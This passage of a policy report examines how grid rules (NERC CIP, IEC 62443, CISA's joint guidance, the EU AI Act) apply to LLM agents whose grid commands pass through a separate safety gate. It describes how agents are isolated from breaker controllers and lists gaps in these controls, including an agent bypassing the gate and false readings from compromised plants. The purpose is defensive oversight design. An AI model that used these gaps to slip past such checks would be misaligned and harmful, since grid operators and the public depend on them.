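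Covered systems need strict control of access and changes, and regular vulnerability checks. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) warns that these duties may be hard to meet when a model changes often or runs with little human oversight. If a vendor releases a new version every month and testing and approval take two weeks, the utility would run the newest version only about half the time. Change control under CIP also focuses on security. It can confirm that an update has not opened a new network connection, but the updated model may still make worse proposals than the old one.

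The rules have gaps for local networks. An older version of NERC's CIP text covers distribution companies that own a remedial action scheme, or a system that automatically disconnects 300 MW or more when frequency or voltage falls. Xia's solar plants have a total capacity of 8.13 MW and are connected to a local network, so a gate for them could be outside the CIP standards. State utility commissions regulate such networks, and none had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona's commission has opened a formal inquiry.

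FERC is extending the rules in some of these areas. ISASecure's *FERC, NERC CIP and the ISA/IEC 62443 Series of Standards* (2025) reports several actions that strengthen protection for lower-impact systems, deal with the risks of running several virtual computers on one machine, and tighten checks on suppliers. The last two could affect an agent directly, since an operator may run it on a virtual machine and buy it from an outside developer.

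IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which contain equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between zones. Other parts of the series cover how components are developed and certified (Waterfall Security, *Cybersecurity in Power Generation*, 2024). In the three-bus example, the agent, the gate and the breaker controllers could each have a zone. One conduit would carry proposals from the agent to the gate, and another would carry signed commands from the gate to the breaker controllers, but none would connect the agent directly to the breaker controllers.

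This is a good way to design the separation that TwinGridShield's proof assumes. The two sets of rules also fit together reasonably well, because CIP places duties on utilities and IEC 62443 lets them buy products that independent testers have already examined. ISASecure argues that this would help utilities comply, although as a certifier it has an interest in that conclusion.

Neither set of rules ensures that the gate's decisions are right. A certified gate may keep out every intruder and still approve an overload because its model contains a wrong rating. False readings can also arrive over a properly protected connection if an attacker controls the solar plants, as in Xia's study.

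### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance with ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, is the document that deals most directly with AI in industrial control. Its recommendations are voluntary.

It advises owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. For the grid, that means comparing the agent with an ordinary optimization program behind the same gate. If the program relieves as many overloads as the agent, the agent adds risk and maintenance without much benefit. None of the gate studies above makes this comparison.

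CISA and its partners recommend testing the system first in simple setups, then on realistic equipment that is not in service, including hardware-in-the-loop tests. They say it should enter production, for further testing, only after enough of these tests. They also want owners to know how often the system raises false alarms compared with true ones. A gate whose refusals are mostly mistakes would do badly on this measure even if it stopped every unsafe command.

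They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Logs should identify the AI separately from other machines and from users, so that investigators can tell which commands it proposed. Owners should set thresholds for returning to conventional control and add the AI's possible failures to their safety and emergency procedures.

The guidance warns that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Whether this rules out an LLM agent behind a gate depends on which component makes the safety decision. If the agent proposes opening line 1–3 for maintenance and the gate blocks the command because the other lines would overload, the gate has made the safety decision using conventional software, which seems compatible with the warning.

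An emergency is different, such as when lines 1–2 and 2–3 are overloaded and someone has to disconnect load within ten minutes. If the operator relies on the LLM to notice the overload and propose disconnecting load, the LLM makes a safety decision even when the gate checks each proposal, because the gate cannot act if the LLM proposes nothing. An operator who follows the guidance would therefore not depend on the LLM in an emergency.

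### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, enable automatic logging, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. For electricity supply, they can generally assess their own compliance.

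These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

A developer could argue that neither part of a gate design is high-risk under the Act. The gate is a safety component, but the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the agent only proposes routine changes and something else protects the grid, it may not be a safety component, even though it is AI. This argument is weaker if the agent proposes emergency load shedding, and weaker still if the gate contains a trained model. A small change in the agent's tasks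 could change the answer, so a utility that plans to use such a system in Europe should get a legal opinion on the exact design.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The documents differ greatly in force:

| Status | Documents |
|---|---|
| Binding on the North American bulk grid | PRC-012-2 and the CIP standards |
| Binding in the EU from December 2027 for this use | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems |
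| Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 |
| Guidance | TR 5469 and the joint guidance of December 2025 |
| In preparation | TS 22440 |

One view is that existing standards are enough. If the gate is conventional software, IEC 61508 covers its development, the CIP standards and IEC 62443 cover its security, and PRC-012-2 provides a model for outside review. CISA and its partners partly support this view, advising owners to include AI in their existing security and risk processes and to test it like any other new control system. A separate AI standard might also distract from ordinary causes of failure, such as wrong line ratings.

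Others argue that agents create problems these rules do not address. Cornell Policy Review's *Unified by Design* argues that utilities cannot ensure accountability or defend against large-scale manipulation without unified oversight and security standards for agents. It warns that one stolen credential could set off disruptions faster than people can respond. The joint guidance itself lists the lack of AI standards for industrial control as a difficulty, because current standards mostly suit office systems. Mondaq describes a regulatory vacuum in the US power industry and raises the question of whether a company faces the same consequences for a violation caused by AI as for one caused by a person.

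The existing rules seem adequate for much of the gate's hardware, software development and access control. They are weakest where the gate's decision depends on the grid, namely on the accuracy of the digital twin, the age of the data and the independence of the evidence. Requirements on these points would be useful even for a gate that checks commands from people or conventional programs. Adding them to existing grid standards would probably take less time than writing new rules for all AI agents.

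Some of this work has started. In August 2026, EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, a project to develop a risk framework with levels of autonomy, templates for evidence from vendors and utilities, and an open-source assessment tool. NERC, PJM and MISO are among the founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. In Britain, Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* is a consultation on good-practice guidance. Neither the EPRI project nor the Ofgem consultation creates a binding requirement.

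Until such work produces something more specific, an operator could organize the evidence as a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the gate would need at least the claims in the following table, which includes the rules on models, measurements and line ratings from earlier sections.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Relevant rule or standard | Gap |
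|---|---|---|---|
| The twin fits the grid | Comparisons with recorded disturbances and with a separate, more detailed model | NERC's model-validation standards (binding) | No required accuracy for a model that approves commands |
| The data are fresh enough | Tests with delayed readings, and logs with source timestamps | TOP-010 and BAL-005 (binding) | No limit on the total age of data when a command takes effect |
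| The margin covers the remaining error | Recorded prediction errors, including some from stressed conditions | FERC Order 881 for line ratings (binding), IEC 61508 for failure targets (voluntary) | No agreed way to turn a failure target into a margin in megawatts |
| The evidence is independent | A map of every data route, and tests with false readings | IEC 61508 on common-cause failures and IEC 62443 on zones (voluntary) | No requirement for a second source of measurements before a command |
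| The agent cannot bypass the gate | Attempts to break in, and a match between breaker movements and authorized commands | CIP (binding), IEC 62443 (voluntary) | Access rules do not require a physical check of each command, and many local networks are outside CIP |
| The fallback works | Handover tests with the gate switched off during an overload | PRC-012-2 for remedial action schemes (binding), the joint guidance (voluntary) | No standard test for cases where refusing a command is dangerous |
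| Changes do not invalidate the case | Version records, and repeated tests after each change | CIP change control (binding), PRC-012-2 for remedial action schemes (binding) | No rule on which tests to repeat when the agent's trained model changes |
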